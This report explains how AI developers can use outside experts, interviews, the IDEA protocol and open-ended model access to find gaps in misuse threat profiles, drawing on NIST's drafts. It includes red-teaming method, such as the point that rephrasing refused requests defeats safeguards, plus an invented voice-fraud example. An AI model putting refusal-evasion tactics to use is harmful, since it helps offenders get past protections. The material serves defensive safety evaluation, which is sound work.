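# Using outside experts and open-ended model access to find gaps in threat models for AI misuse

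## What a threat profile is, and why a developer's own list has gaps

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. It is hardest to foresee with large general-purpose models, which answer questions, write code, hold conversations and produce images or speech. A developer may offer such a model to millions of people without knowing what each of them wants from it, and most of the abilities that could help a criminal also help everyone else. So before release, developers try to work out who might misuse a model, for what purpose and how. They list these threats, test the model against the list and build protections against the threats on it.

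The people who write these lists mostly work at AI companies. Few of them have investigated a fraud, run a microbiology laboratory or defended a power grid. A developer can ask people who have done such things to read the list and point out what is missing. It can also give them open-ended access to the model to see what misuses they find.

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. NIST's AI Safety Institute issued them as a second public draft in January 2025. A threat profile, which many developers call a "threat model", is one entry on the developer's list. For each one, NIST asks developers to identify the actor or actors who may misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, how the model's capabilities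 are relevant to each task, and the harm itself.

The same draft's glossary divides the profile slightly differently, into a malicious task, an actor, a way of using the model and a mechanism of harm. The version with a chain is more useful because, as NIST notes elsewhere in the draft, serious harms often require a series of tasks to succeed, and a model may help with only some of them. In the first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a profile had only three parts (capabilities, actor, malicious tasks), and a developer could fill it in without asking what else the actor would have to get done.

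### One profile worked through

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can speak on the phone in a voice copied from a recording. One profile on its list might cover invoice fraud. This example and its figures are invented. The actor is a small criminal group with some time, a little money and no contacts inside the companies it targets. The harm is that a company pays a false invoice and never recovers the money. The chain of tasks connects the actor to the harm.

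| Task | What the group can do without the model | What the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Learn who approves payments at the company | Read public websites, telephone and ask | Some saving of time |
| Produce a believable invoice | Imitate a real one with office software | Little, perhaps better language |
| Persuade an accounts clerk to pay | Send emails, or call in a voice the clerk does not know | A great deal: the clerk hears her own finance director |
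| Collect the money before the bank reverses the payment | Rely on accomplices with bank accounts | Almost nothing |

The middle column is there because of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. NIST limits its guidelines to this added risk and tells developers to measure it against the alternatives an actor already has, including other AI models.

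Suppose groups of this kind make 1,000 attempts a year without the model, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected harm, probability multiplied by size, is $1 million a year. With the model, the groups make 2,000 attempts and 3% succeed, so the expected harm is $3 million. The marginal risk is the $2 million difference, which comes from both more attempts and a higher success rate. But if a rival's product already copies voices just as well, the baseline is close to $3 million and the new model adds almost no risk.

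That last case shows a weakness in measuring only marginal risk. Ten developers could each release a voice model slightly better than the one before, and each could truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total losses climbed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document* criticised NIST for not distinguishing absolute from marginal risk in the 2024 draft. The criticism was only partly fair, because NIST had already told developers in that draft to compare the model with an actor's alternative resources, though it didn't use the term "marginal risk". In January 2025, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* listed the emphasis on marginal risk among the main revisions.

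If the fraudster is an employee in the company's own accounts department instead of a criminal group, the harm and the capability stay the same. But the employee already knows who approves payments and has real invoices, so the model doesn't help her with either of those tasks. She still lacks the director's spoken approval, which the copied voice supplies.

The two also need different protections. A developer might catch the group by noticing one account that calls dozens of companies in dozens of voices. But a developer that had thought only of the group could build a good detector for call volume and still miss the employee, who makes a single call, so the two belong on the list as separate profiles. NIST makes the same point with a cyber example. A criminal organisation and a nation state might both use a model to find software vulnerabilities automatically, but they would use the ability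 in different ways, and NIST counts these as distinct profiles.

### What depends on the list

Nearly everything else a developer does about misuse starts from this list. Under NIST's guidelines, a developer estimates the likelihood and impact of each profile, then uses those estimates to choose which capabilities to evaluate, which protections to plan and build, and how closely to guard the model against theft. Finally, it weighs the remaining risk and decides whether to release the model.

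If a threat profile is missing from the developer's list, nobody estimates how likely that misuse is, so nobody writes a test for it or sets aside money or staff to protect against it. The developer then makes the release decision as if the risk were zero. It may have excellent test results for other misuses and still know nothing about the one that matters.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the problem using a bank that hires a team to break into its vault. If the bank worries about burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it worries about someone talking an employee into opening the door, it gives them personnel files. Either test can be a good one, but a team with lockpicks learns nothing about gullible employees, so a bank whose vault stays locked may have a false sense of security. CSET is discussing the design of a single test, where the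 threat model determines what the testers may try and what counts as a harmful result. The problem is worse for a whole list of threat profiles, because a developer can repeat a bad test but won't run any test for a profile that nobody wrote down.

Omissions do not always do much harm. A protection built for one profile can also work against a similar one. For example, a model that refuses to copy any voice without the speaker's consent hampers both the criminal group and the dishonest employee. Developers can also learn about unlisted misuse after release, and NIST recommends monitoring, reporting channels and bounties for that purpose, but by then someone may already have been harmed. A developer that has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then copy and run) also has very little power to withdraw the model.

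### Three kinds of testing

Developers and journalists use "red-teaming" for several activities that have little in common. NIST's glossary entry is broad enough to include searching for security flaws, provoking discriminatory answers and looking for new kinds of misuse. The question testers are trying to answer is a useful way to distinguish these activities.

A capability evaluation measures how well the model does this task. For the voice model, the developer could play real and copied recordings to people who know the speaker and count how often they can tell them apart. NIST wants developers to run such evaluations during training, after training and again once the model is part of a product, and to describe them in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. It also wants evaluators to get the best performance they can from the model by adjusting prompts, adding software tools or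 training it further, because a determined offender might do the same.

A developer needs safeguard red-teaming to find out whether someone can defeat a model's protections and reach a particular goal. The testers receive the protected model and are told, for example, to make a telephone call in the voice of a person who never agreed to it. NIST recommends a clearly defined task, a measure of success and incentives for the team to succeed. It also asks developers to compare the team's skill, time and resources with those of the actor they have in mind. If a capable team fails, the developer has some evidence about how well the protections work against that one goal.

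In open-ended exploration, an expert uses the model with no fixed task to find out what someone could do with it that is not on the developer's list. A bank's fraud investigator might spend a day with the voice model and come away less worried about the voice than about the model's ability to keep up a friendly correspondence with hundreds of accounts clerks for months before anyone mentions an invoice. Nobody at the developer had written down that chain of tasks. She hasn't measured anything, so she cannot say how often clerks would fall for it or whether the model's protections would stop a real offender. Answering those questions takes the other two kinds of testing, which the developer can set up only once it has her description.

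A statement that "external experts red-teamed the model" is little evidence of whether the list has gaps, because the developer may have given the experts a goal, in which case they tested something it had already thought of. Experts with a fixed goal sometimes find a new pathway, but nobody has asked them to look for one, and a team that is paid for reaching its goal has some reason not to explore anything else.

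### Why internal lists have gaps

NIST acknowledges that developers have the most insight into a model's design, development and baseline capabilities. The gaps in their threat profiles have other causes.

One reason a developer's own list has gaps is that its models are general-purpose. The developer can't go through all the uses and ask what could go wrong with each, as the maker of a single-purpose tool can, because other firms build the model into their own products and users take it into fields that, in NIST's words, were "not expressly considered by the developer".

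Gaps are more likely because NIST asks for the list before training begins, so developers have to forecast what the model will be able to do. More data, computing power and parameters tend to improve performance, but NIST concedes that these are rough guides with an uncertain relation to any particular capability. Its main remedy is to study proxy models, which are deployed models of similar ability, and to collect evidence of how people have misused them. This is sensible, but it works best for misuse that someone has already noticed.

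A developer's list can also have gaps because the developer lacks the relevant knowledge. NIST observes that information about chemical and biological weapons may be closely guarded, and that a developer may have neither the specialists to assess such a risk nor access to them. Without a specialist, the developer cannot tell whether the chain of tasks in a profile is realistic, or whether an easier route exists that it has never heard of. The missing knowledge is not always secret. For example, a team of machine-learning engineers is unlikely to know how accounts departments check a change of bank details in practice.

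Developers also tend to take the headings for their lists from existing ones. NIST opens the 2025 draft with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber-attacks and abusive sexual imagery, and it added long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. NIST had told developers in 2024 to consider known misuse risks, and in a note on listing key profiles it cited the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic. It makes sense to begin with these categories, because the harms are grave and shared headings let developers pool what they learn. But people who start from a set of headings tend to list threats that fit them, so if every developer starts from the same set, their lists are likely to miss the same threats.

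Fraud, for example, is absent from the opening scenarios of the 2025 draft, although NIST mentions AI-enabled fraud in an appendix on protections. Some developers may leave fraud out on purpose because they reserve the list for larger-scale harms. Others can dispute that decision, but it is different from never having considered fraud.

To judge a misuse pathway, a developer also has to imagine how an offender would go about it, with the offender's patience, contacts and equipment. NIST doubts that developers can always simulate these, and notes that realistic imitation may be too dangerous or unethical, for instance if it meant making a volatile substance or harming real people. Offenders may also have existing tools that suit them better than any AI model. A developer who is guessing may therefore list spectacular misuses that no offender would bother with and overlook dull ones that would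 save an offender a week of work. The Federation of American Scientists thought that NIST's 2024 draft gave too little weight to people with lived experience of the risks and lacked a structured way to explore the full range of misuse. In the fraud example, those people would include clerks whom fraudsters have deceived.

Outside experts help more with some of these gaps than with others. They can supply missing knowledge of a field, or of how offenders behave, in an ordinary conversation. But an expert can't know about a capability that nobody predicted until she has used the model, which is the best argument for adding open-ended exploration to a meeting. An expert can help with inherited headings only if the developer looks for her outside the familiar categories. Ten virologists, for example, will improve the entries on viruses but probably won't identify missing headings.

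### The practice in NIST's two drafts

The first practice in NIST's July 2024 guidelines is to keep a list of threat profiles. NIST said developers should consider consulting external experts to help find gaps in the profiles, and might give them access to a model for "open-ended experimentation" to find other ways people could misuse it. NIST added that such consultation might be particularly relevant to making sure the profiles covered "the most significant expected ways" of misuse, which doesn't require covering every conceivable one.

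The January 2025 draft keeps the idea but changes it in three ways. The recommendation now appears under a practice on forecasting the model's capabilities, which comes before the practice on writing profiles. The access is now to "intermediate model checkpoints", which are copies of the model saved partway through training. NIST now writes only "experts", without the word "external". In the practice on profiles, NIST now suggests using real data, case studies or expert opinions to help identify gaps, but does not mention access to a model. NIST has also removed the sentence about the most significant expected misuses, but still recommends that developers document why they judged their coverage adequate.

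The reference to checkpoints is an improvement, since a finding made during training leaves time to write a test and build a protection. But it fits poorly in a practice about forecasting, because a checkpoint exists only after training has started, and an unfinished model may lack the ability that an expert would have noticed. Dropping "external" looks like a loss, because a developer could now fully follow the recommendation with its own staff, and most of the gaps described above are gaps in what those staff know.

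In its announcement of the new draft, NIST gave no reason for the change and did not list it among the five main revisions. Elsewhere the agency still recommends less restricted access for vetted external researchers, and it added a passage on the role of third-party evaluators, so it would be a mistake to read the change as a rejection of outsiders. However, NIST's advice on safeguard red-teaming also softened. In 2024 it told developers to rely on red teams of external experts who were meaningfully independent, but by 2025 independence from the developer was only one of several factors to consider.

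NIST took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025 and does not seem to have published a final version. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the web page for the institute's guidance, lists the second public draft but no final version. This is weak evidence, because the page was last updated in January 2025, before the comment period closed. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

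The centre then moved on to other documents in the series, asking in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for comments by 31 March 2026 on a draft about benchmark tests. On 16 October 2026 the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, joined two US security agencies in publishing ten practices for incidents during training and evaluation, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Those practices cover AI agents that act without instruction, not people who misuse a model on purpose.

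NIST's guidance on using experts to find gaps is therefore short, voluntary and still in draft. The policy institute RAND told NIST in *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) that developers needed more specific recommendations on threat profiles. The four-part profile of January 2025 partly provides these. NIST still offers one recommendation on experts, which begins with "Consider", and the main text of neither draft explains how a developer should find experts, what to ask them or how long they need with the model.

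## Choosing the experts and questioning them before they use the model

In its 2024 draft, NIST asked for outside experts with "relevant expertise and responsibilities". The responsibilities matter because a criminologist may know the research on invoice fraud, but the bank employee who decides each morning which payments to stop knows what fraudsters tried last week. A developer will usually want both kinds of expert. The fields it should look in depend on what is wrong with its list of threats.

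### What each kind of expert can see

| Expert | What she is well placed to notice | What she may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Bench scientist, who does laboratory work herself | Which tasks in a biological or chemical profile are hard in practice | Harms that need no laboratory |
| Fraud or child-protection investigator | How offenders really work, what they find tedious and where they get caught | Abilities that no offender has had yet |
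| Intelligence official | Which groups want to cause serious harm and what they have tried | Ordinary crime; she may also be unable to share what she knows |
| Public-health official | How a disease or a rumour about one would spread, and how people would react | Technical obstacles earlier in the chain |
| Security researcher | Weaknesses in software and in the systems around the model | Crimes that need only a telephone and patience |
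| Specialist evaluation group, which tests AI models for a living | What current models can do and where they have surprised testers | Fields outside its own tests |
| Person who has been a target of abuse, or an advocate for such people | How the harm began and where help failed | How the offender prepared |

The right-hand column shows why a panel should be mixed. In joint comments on NIST's 2024 draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society, two US non-profits that study technology's effects on society, warned that teams with narrow expertise may concentrate on elaborate misuse and neglect simpler kinds. Specialists in complex cyber-attacks might hardly consider phishing, in which an offender tricks someone into handing over a password. Specialists in experiments that give viruses new abilities might not think of someone using the model to spread disinformation about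 an outbreak.

Both examples are hypothetical, and the comments concern red teams, but the point applies at least as strongly to a threat list. The two organisations want to keep the specialists, who know more ways to misuse a model than generalists do and may resemble the more knowledgeable offenders. They also want to add phishing researchers, epidemiologists, social psychologists who understand why deception works, and advocates who work to prevent violence against women.

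Developers can easily overlook people who have been targets of abuse, because nothing on a CV marks them as experts. Yet these people often know things about the actor that the developer has only guessed. The joint comments link AI-generated intimate images to existing patterns of abuse by partners. If a developer's profile for such images has a stranger as the actor, anyone who works at a women's refuge could point out that a former partner already has photographs, knows where the woman works and wants to hurt one person rather than make money. A developer who has the wrong actor has probably written the wrong chain of tasks as well.

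People harmed by misuse also have a claim to be heard. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and observations of three public red-teaming events. They ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used", and object that these events let people evaluate systems only after companies have built them. A developer that consults affected people while it is still writing its threat profiles partly answers this objection, because what they say can still change what it builds.

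A survivor's experience is limited as evidence because she knows only her own case and may never have learned how the offender prepared. She may also suffer from retelling it. An advocate who has supported hundreds of survivors can describe the patterns across their cases without asking anyone to relive one, so she is usually the better person to consult first. However, the advocate will know less about people who never sought help.

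### Choosing by the weak places in the list

To find the weak places, a developer can go through each profile task by task and write down who supplied the information. In the invoice-fraud profile worked through earlier, the criminal group relied on accomplices to collect the money, and the model added "almost nothing" to that task. If the developer only assumed this, it needs to ask someone who investigates money laundering, since experts on voice cloning would not have corrected the entry. The investigator might answer that groups struggle to find accomplices, that they recruit them through false job advertisements, and that a model able to correspond with a thousand applicants would help them a lot.

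The same exercise shows which actors never appear. If a list includes forty criminal gangs but no employees, relatives or teenagers, the developer should talk to people who deal with those actors. The developer can also compare the list's headings with police statistics, complaints to consumer agencies and the caseloads of charities. If a harm is common in those records but missing from the list, the developer has reason to call someone who works on it.

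Each expert chosen this way addresses a doubt the developer already had. To learn about things it never doubted, the developer should reserve some places, perhaps one in five (though that fraction is a guess), for people the list would not have led it to. Someone who answers calls on a general victim-support line would be a good choice because they hear about all kinds of crime.

The developer can then find people quickly by asking experts to recommend others, but experts recommend people they know. Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, recruited participants partly this way to list issues raised by military uses of AI. They aimed for a balance of fields, yet 26 of their 33 participants came from the humanities and social sciences. To widen the search, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting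 improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked each participant in a study of the Great Barrier Reef to nominate three experts and three people who wouldn't count as experts but might have some insight.

Impressive credentials are a poor guide to some of what a developer needs from an expert. Hemming and colleagues cite research from many fields in which experience, education and peer reputation did not predict how well people judge under uncertainty. This matters most later, when experts estimate how large a risk is. Experience is plainly useful for finding pathways, but an expert also has to apply her knowledge to circumstances that have never arisen. A developer can check for this in a first conversation by describing an ability that no tool yet has and asking what would change in her field.

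### Independence, and what to keep inside

In its comments on NIST's 2025 draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that developers should not rely exclusively on experts they employ, because employees, unlike independent experts, have a strong interest in the outcome of a risk assessment. The Center wanted NIST to encourage developers to involve independent experts in writing threat profiles, designing capability evaluations and red-teaming. It also wanted NIST to say explicitly that social scientists count as experts, because a threat profile depends as much on facts about offenders' behaviour as on facts about the model.

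Independence is a separate reason to use outside experts, apart from their knowledge. A developer that knows no virology can hire a virologist, but after two years she will probably own shares in the company, have friends on the product team and think about misuse in the company's categories. An outside consultant who earns most of her income from one developer brings new knowledge but very little independence. The developer should therefore ask what each candidate knows that its staff don't, and what the candidate could lose by sharing it.

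The Center for Democracy & Technology acknowledges reasons to use internal experts. An accurate profile may depend on sensitive information that the developer can't safely share, and the developer may hesitate to give outsiders details of the model's design. Internal experts are also faster to consult, because a developer can question its own staff the same day, while an outsider may need a contract and a background check. A list of a model's most harmful uses would also be a target for theft, and each additional person who sees it could leak it.

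Most of these reasons apply only to particular facts, not to the whole consultation. A fraud investigator needs to know that the developer's voice model can keep up a convincing telephone call for twenty minutes, but not how it was trained. Outsiders can therefore work from a plain description of the model's abilities, and insiders can check the resulting pathways against confidential details. This is harder when a pathway is itself an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. The developer may then have to rely on two or three carefully vetted outsiders, which is still better than none.

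Outside experts have interests that can affect what they tell the developer. A consultant who sells fraud detection gains if the developer worries about fraud, and a researcher who hopes for a job or early access has a reason to be agreeable. In 2024, NIST asked for red teams whose incentives don't conflict with their goal. When the goal is to find gaps, the most damaging conflict is a reason to keep quiet, because a developer can examine and reject an exaggerated pathway but can't examine one that nobody mentioned. An expert known for raising alarms may well deserve a place, provided that the developer knows what she gains from raising them. Everyone who takes part, including the developer's own staff, should declare their employers, clients, shares and research funding in writing.

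The same reasoning applies to pay. A fee for each accepted pathway would encourage experts to submit long lists of small variations, and a bonus for an on-time release would encourage them to keep quiet about gaps they find. A day rate, paid whether or not the expert finds anything, avoids both problems. It should be as high for a refuge worker as for a professor, because small charities can't lend their staff for free.

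The developer and the expert should settle publication rights before the work starts, when neither knows what she will find. A reasonable agreement would let her say publicly that she took part, what the developer asked her, how long she had and whether the developer acted on her advice. The developer could stop her from publishing hazardous details and trade secrets, but not criticism. If they disagree about what is hazardous, someone they both named in the contract should decide. An expert who may publish nothing can still find gaps, but the public has little reason to be reassured by her involvement.

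Some of what a developer needs to know is secret and available only to people with security clearances. NIST's 2025 draft suggests that government agencies coordinate work on sensitive misuse risks in classified settings. A developer with no cleared staff could send an agency its list and ask whether anything important is missing. Even a reply that named only a heading would help, though the agency might feel unable to give one. Cleared employees can hear more, but they may be unable to tell colleagues why a profile was added. A clearance shows only that a government trusts someone with secrets, so a cleared expert on the developer's payroll is no more independent than the rest of its staff.

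### Interviews and premortems

Much of what outside experts know does not depend on the particular model, so the developer can collect it before deciding whether to give them access, which version to offer and what legal protection they would need.

The team should first interview the experts separately, and should not show them its list of profiles until halfway through each conversation. Hemming and colleagues limited the background information in their questionnaire because such material can steer people's answers. An expert who starts by reading forty profiles is likely to spend the hour correcting them.

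Questions about real cases are a good way to start the interview. An interviewer might ask a fraud investigator to describe her last three cases and say where each offender nearly gave up. The interviewer then describes what the model can do and asks which of those obstacles would remain. The investigator reads the profiles in her field only after answering these questions, and marks the tasks that are wrong, missing or harder than any offender would bother with.

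A premortem, in which people assume that a plan has already failed and explain why, can help experts who dislike speculating. The interviewer might say: "It is a year after release. Several hundred pensioners have lost their savings, someone used our model to do it, and nothing on our list describes how. What happened?" An expert who is asked only whether someone could misuse the model can say yes and stop. To explain a harm that has already happened, the expert has to describe an offender, a sequence of steps and an outcome, which are most of the parts of a threat profile. The interviewer should ask for several stories with different offenders, because the first may repeat a recent news report. In biology and chemistry, the expert should describe only the kind of pathway, and the interviewer should keep any technical details out of the notes.

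### The IDEA protocol, step by step

Separate interviews leave the developer with suggestions that nobody has compared. In the Delphi method, experts answer questions privately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a later variant in which they also talk to one another between rounds. Researchers have used it in intelligence analysis and biosecurity, according to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*. The version that Hereth and colleagues used is close to what a developer needs, because they were building a list and not just estimating numbers.

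1. Each expert submits ideas privately. Hereth and colleagues asked for issues that were new, plausible, serious and specific, and told participants not to offer broad topics. After merging duplicates, they had 62 issues. A developer would ask for an actor, a chain of tasks and a harm.
2. Every expert scores every idea alone. The 33 participants gave each issue a different score from 0 to 1,000 and noted whether they had heard of it before. The organisers then adjusted for each person's average and spread, so that a generous marker had no more influence than a harsh one.
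3. The organisers make a shortlist and assign at least two "cynics" to each item. A cynic researches an idea that someone else proposed, so at least three people arrive at the discussion knowing it well.
4. The experts discuss the shortlist. Twenty of the participants met for two days in Boston. They tried to agree on what technical terms meant, but they didn't have to agree on the scores.
5. Each expert scores the ideas again, in private, and the organisers combine the results mathematically.

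Hereth and colleagues finished with 12 issues after dropping or merging the other 50. A developer should instead keep every item, though it can use the scores to decide what to examine first. If only one expert understands a pathway, the others may give it low scores that pull down its average, even though such a pathway is especially likely to be missing from the developer's list. The developer should also look more closely at any pathway that most of the panel had never heard of.

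The case for having experts answer alone first rests mainly on brainstorming research. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) compared teams that worked together throughout with groups whose members first worked alone. The groups that began alone produced about three times as many ideas in the same time, and their average and best ideas were both better. Ideas that built on someone else's were worse on average.

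Girotra and colleagues summarise three explanations from earlier research. In a group, some people leave the work to others, some keep ideas to themselves for fear of a bad reaction, and everyone has to wait while one person speaks. Fear of a bad reaction could be a serious problem on a panel where a charity worker sits beside an intelligence official.

The finding about the best ideas should be treated with some caution. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From* describes what seems to be an earlier draft by the same three researchers, with the opposite result: given equal time, teams that worked together throughout produced the better top ideas. The finding about quantity is much firmer, since many experiments have found that people produce more ideas alone than in a group. Quantity matters here because a developer can discard poor suggestions later. But Girotra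 and colleagues also found that both kinds of group were weak at judging the quality of their own ideas, which is another reason not to delete any during a workshop.

The evidence for discussion and a second round comes from a forecasting task. Hemming and colleagues divided 76 people into eight groups, asked them to estimate 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature, and compared the estimates with the actual results. The pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than the individual ones, and both improved when people made a second private estimate after discussion. Forecasting measurements is very different from imagining how someone might commit a crime, so the study is better evidence for using discussion to clarify and weigh pathways than to discover them.

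Answers should stay anonymous through both rounds. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* kept scores anonymous and did not seek consensus, to prevent peer pressure from distorting judgement. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for researchers who run trials in rare diseases, recommends removing names from the answers before the group sees them, so that seniority and reputation carry less weight.

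### How many experts?

Usability researchers, who watch people use a product to find faults in its design, have a formula for a similar question. Let p be the chance that one expert notices a particular pathway. The chance that she misses it is 1 − p, and the chance that n experts all miss it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each expert has a 20% chance of seeing the pathway, a group of five has a 67% chance of finding it and a group of ten has an 89% chance. If each expert has only a 3% chance, a group of ten has a 26% chance, and it would take 76 experts to reach 90%.

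*Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000) did much to make the formula famous. Nielsen and Tom Landauer had found that, across many projects, a single user revealed 31% of a design's problems on average, so five users would reveal about 85%. But a particular group of five may find far fewer. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) describes a test with 60 users, from which the researcher drew random sets. Some sets of five had found 99% of the problems and others only 55%, while every set of ten had found at least 80%.

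A developer has no such average for misuse pathways, and an average could mislead it anyway. Suppose that any one expert has a 39% chance of seeing each of the fairly obvious missing pathways and a 1% chance of seeing each of the obscure ones, and that there are equally many of both. The average is still 20%, but ten experts would find about 99% of the obvious pathways and 10% of the obscure ones. That is 54% overall, instead of the 89% they would find if every pathway had a 20% chance of being seen. According to *Why and when five test users aren't enough*, the formula can also hold for a simple count of problems and still be highly misleading once their severity matters. Missing one catastrophic pathway would matter more than finding a dozen minor ones.

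The formula also requires the experts to be independent, meaning that whether one notices a pathway doesn't affect the chance that another does. Ten virologists who learned from the same textbooks and attend the same conferences will tend to miss the same things. If all ten know exactly the same things, their combined chance of noticing the pathway is 20%, the same as for one of them alone. A group discussion held too early can have a similar effect, because everyone starts to follow the first speaker's idea.

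For these reasons, adding experts from different fields usually helps more than adding experts of the same kind. If each of ten virologists has a 3% chance of noticing a pathway, the panel has a 26% chance that at least one of them will. Ten more virologists would raise that to 46%, even if they were fully independent. Adding two fraud investigators with a 40% chance each instead would raise it to 73%. The developer can't know these percentages in advance, but it can often tell whether a candidate's experience resembles that of the people it already has.

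Nielsen limited the formula to comparable users. For a product with three or more very different groups of users, he recommended testing three people from each group. He also preferred three tests with five users each to one test with fifteen, so that the designers could fix faults between tests. A developer might similarly consult three experts in each of five fields, in two or three rounds, and revise its list and its choice of fields after each round. Three per field is a minimum, because Nielsen kept his groups small on the expectation that different kinds of user would run into many of the same problems, and a virologist and a fraud investigator have much less in common.

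## Deciding what access to give

Interviews bring out what experts already know, but to find misuses that depend on a new model's abilities, the developer has to let experts use the model. What they find depends heavily on which version they get. If the test model refuses to copy any voice, a fraud investigator will learn little about voice fraud. A virologist may learn a great deal from a model that answers everything, but her notes would be dangerous if they leaked.

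### Which version of the model

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, compared four versions of a model that a developer might give outside testers. They distinguished protections in the model itself, such as training that makes it refuse certain requests, from protections in the system around it. System protections include classifiers, which are programs that scan questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. Applied to the search for missing threats, their table from November 2024 comes to roughly this:

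| Version | Gaps it can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model with no protections | Misuses that the finished model would refuse to help with | Abilities that later training will add; whether the planned protections would work |
| Unreleased model with some protections, such as refusals | Misuses that the model itself fails to recognise | Everything behind the refusals |
| Unreleased model with refusals and system protections | Misuses that get past both | Everything that either one blocks; whether staff who monitor accounts would notice an offender |
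| Released product | Misuses that rely on the whole product, including its links to other services | Everything its protections block; the finding also comes after the public has the model |

When a model refuses, an expert will often stop. She may conclude that the model lacks the ability, or that the protection would also hold against an offender, and in either case the pathway stays off the list. Offenders can be more persistent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pathway needs answers to five questions and the production model refuses each one half of the time. An expert who asks each question once has a 3% chance of getting all five answers, because 0.5^5 is about 0.03. An offender who asks each question five times in different words has a 97% chance of getting any one answer and about an 85% chance of getting all five. The offender's real chance would be lower, because refusals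 aren't independent and a model that refuses one wording often refuses the next, but it would still be much higher than the expert's result suggests.

Using a model with its safeguards turned off removes this problem. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025, both companies relaxed some external safeguards because they would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

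In fraud, most of an offender's requests look innocent one at a time, so a fully protected model will draft an invoice, summarise a company's website or write a friendly email to a clerk. The production model's safeguards therefore block much less of a fraud investigator's work than a virologist's, and the production model is also the one an offender would actually use. In biology, chemistry and cyber-attacks, where models may refuse whole subjects, an expert should explore with the safeguards-off model and then test any pathway she finds on the production model. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) also allows for testers using several versions of a model in one campaign.

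An early checkpoint can mislead an expert even if it never refuses. It may lack abilities that the finished model will have, and it may not have been through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Ahmad and colleagues warned that models without post-training are harder to use, less helpful and generally don't show their full abilities. A chemist who gets muddled answers from such a checkpoint may report that a pathway is unrealistic, even though the released model may later make it easy.

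The developer should therefore treat an early "no" as provisional and ask the same expert again when the model is nearly finished. An early "yes" is stronger evidence, although further changes to the model can make it outdated too.

The first row of the table has become the most outdated since 2024, because Ahmad and colleagues mostly had unfinished models in mind. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, has since received "railfree" or "helpful-only" models from OpenAI, which lack the usual refusals and filters. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for what SecureBio understood to be the representative launch candidate and for a railfree version of the same checkpoint. An expert with such a model can see nearly everything the finished model can do.

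Outside testers have also gained more freedom to choose their methods. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside groups secure access to early checkpoints for what it called "open-ended testing", in which teams used their own methods to assess a particular capability, such as offensive cybersecurity. This allows more freedom than a fixed script but less than open-ended exploration, in which the expert also chooses the subject.

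### Interface, tools, fine-tuning and reasoning

Most experts will want a chat window. Ahmad and colleagues point out that an interface like ChatGPT's allows more exploration than a form that limits testers to set tasks. But a person typing in a chat window can hold only one conversation at a time. If the fraud investigator suspects that the model could correspond with hundreds of clerks at once, she needs a programming interface (API), which lets software send requests automatically, and probably an engineer to write that software.

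She may also need the developer to lift its usual limit on requests, or she will see less than a gang with a hundred accounts would. Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024), in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, suggested lifting such limits for outside testers. Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US non-profit, they argued that ordinary commercial APIs may not give outsiders enough information to assess a model accurately.

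An API may leave out features of the finished product, such as memory or voice, which hides the misuses that depend on them. According to Ahmad and colleagues, testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. Testers working only in text would not have noticed this.

Tools matter for a similar reason. A model that can browse the web, run code and send messages may complete a chain of tasks that a model in a bare chat window can only describe. OpenAI notes that the "harness", the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps track of its work, can change how well the system recovers from mistakes. An expert who tests without tools may miss pathways in which the model does the tedious work itself. If she tests with a harness that few offenders could build, she may overestimate the risk, so the developer should tell her how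 hard the setup would be to copy.

Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of chosen examples. Ee and colleagues wanted special research APIs that offer it, along with access to several models from the same family. Giving experts fine-tuning access matters most when the developer plans to publish the model's weights or sell fine-tuning as a service, because offenders will then be able to fine-tune the model too. An expert could find, for instance, that training on a few hundred real scam letters takes the model from mediocre to good at imitating a bank's style. If users will never be able to fine-tune the model, an offender could do this only after stealing it. Few fraud investigators or refuge workers can fine-tune a model, so the developer would also have to lend them someone who can.

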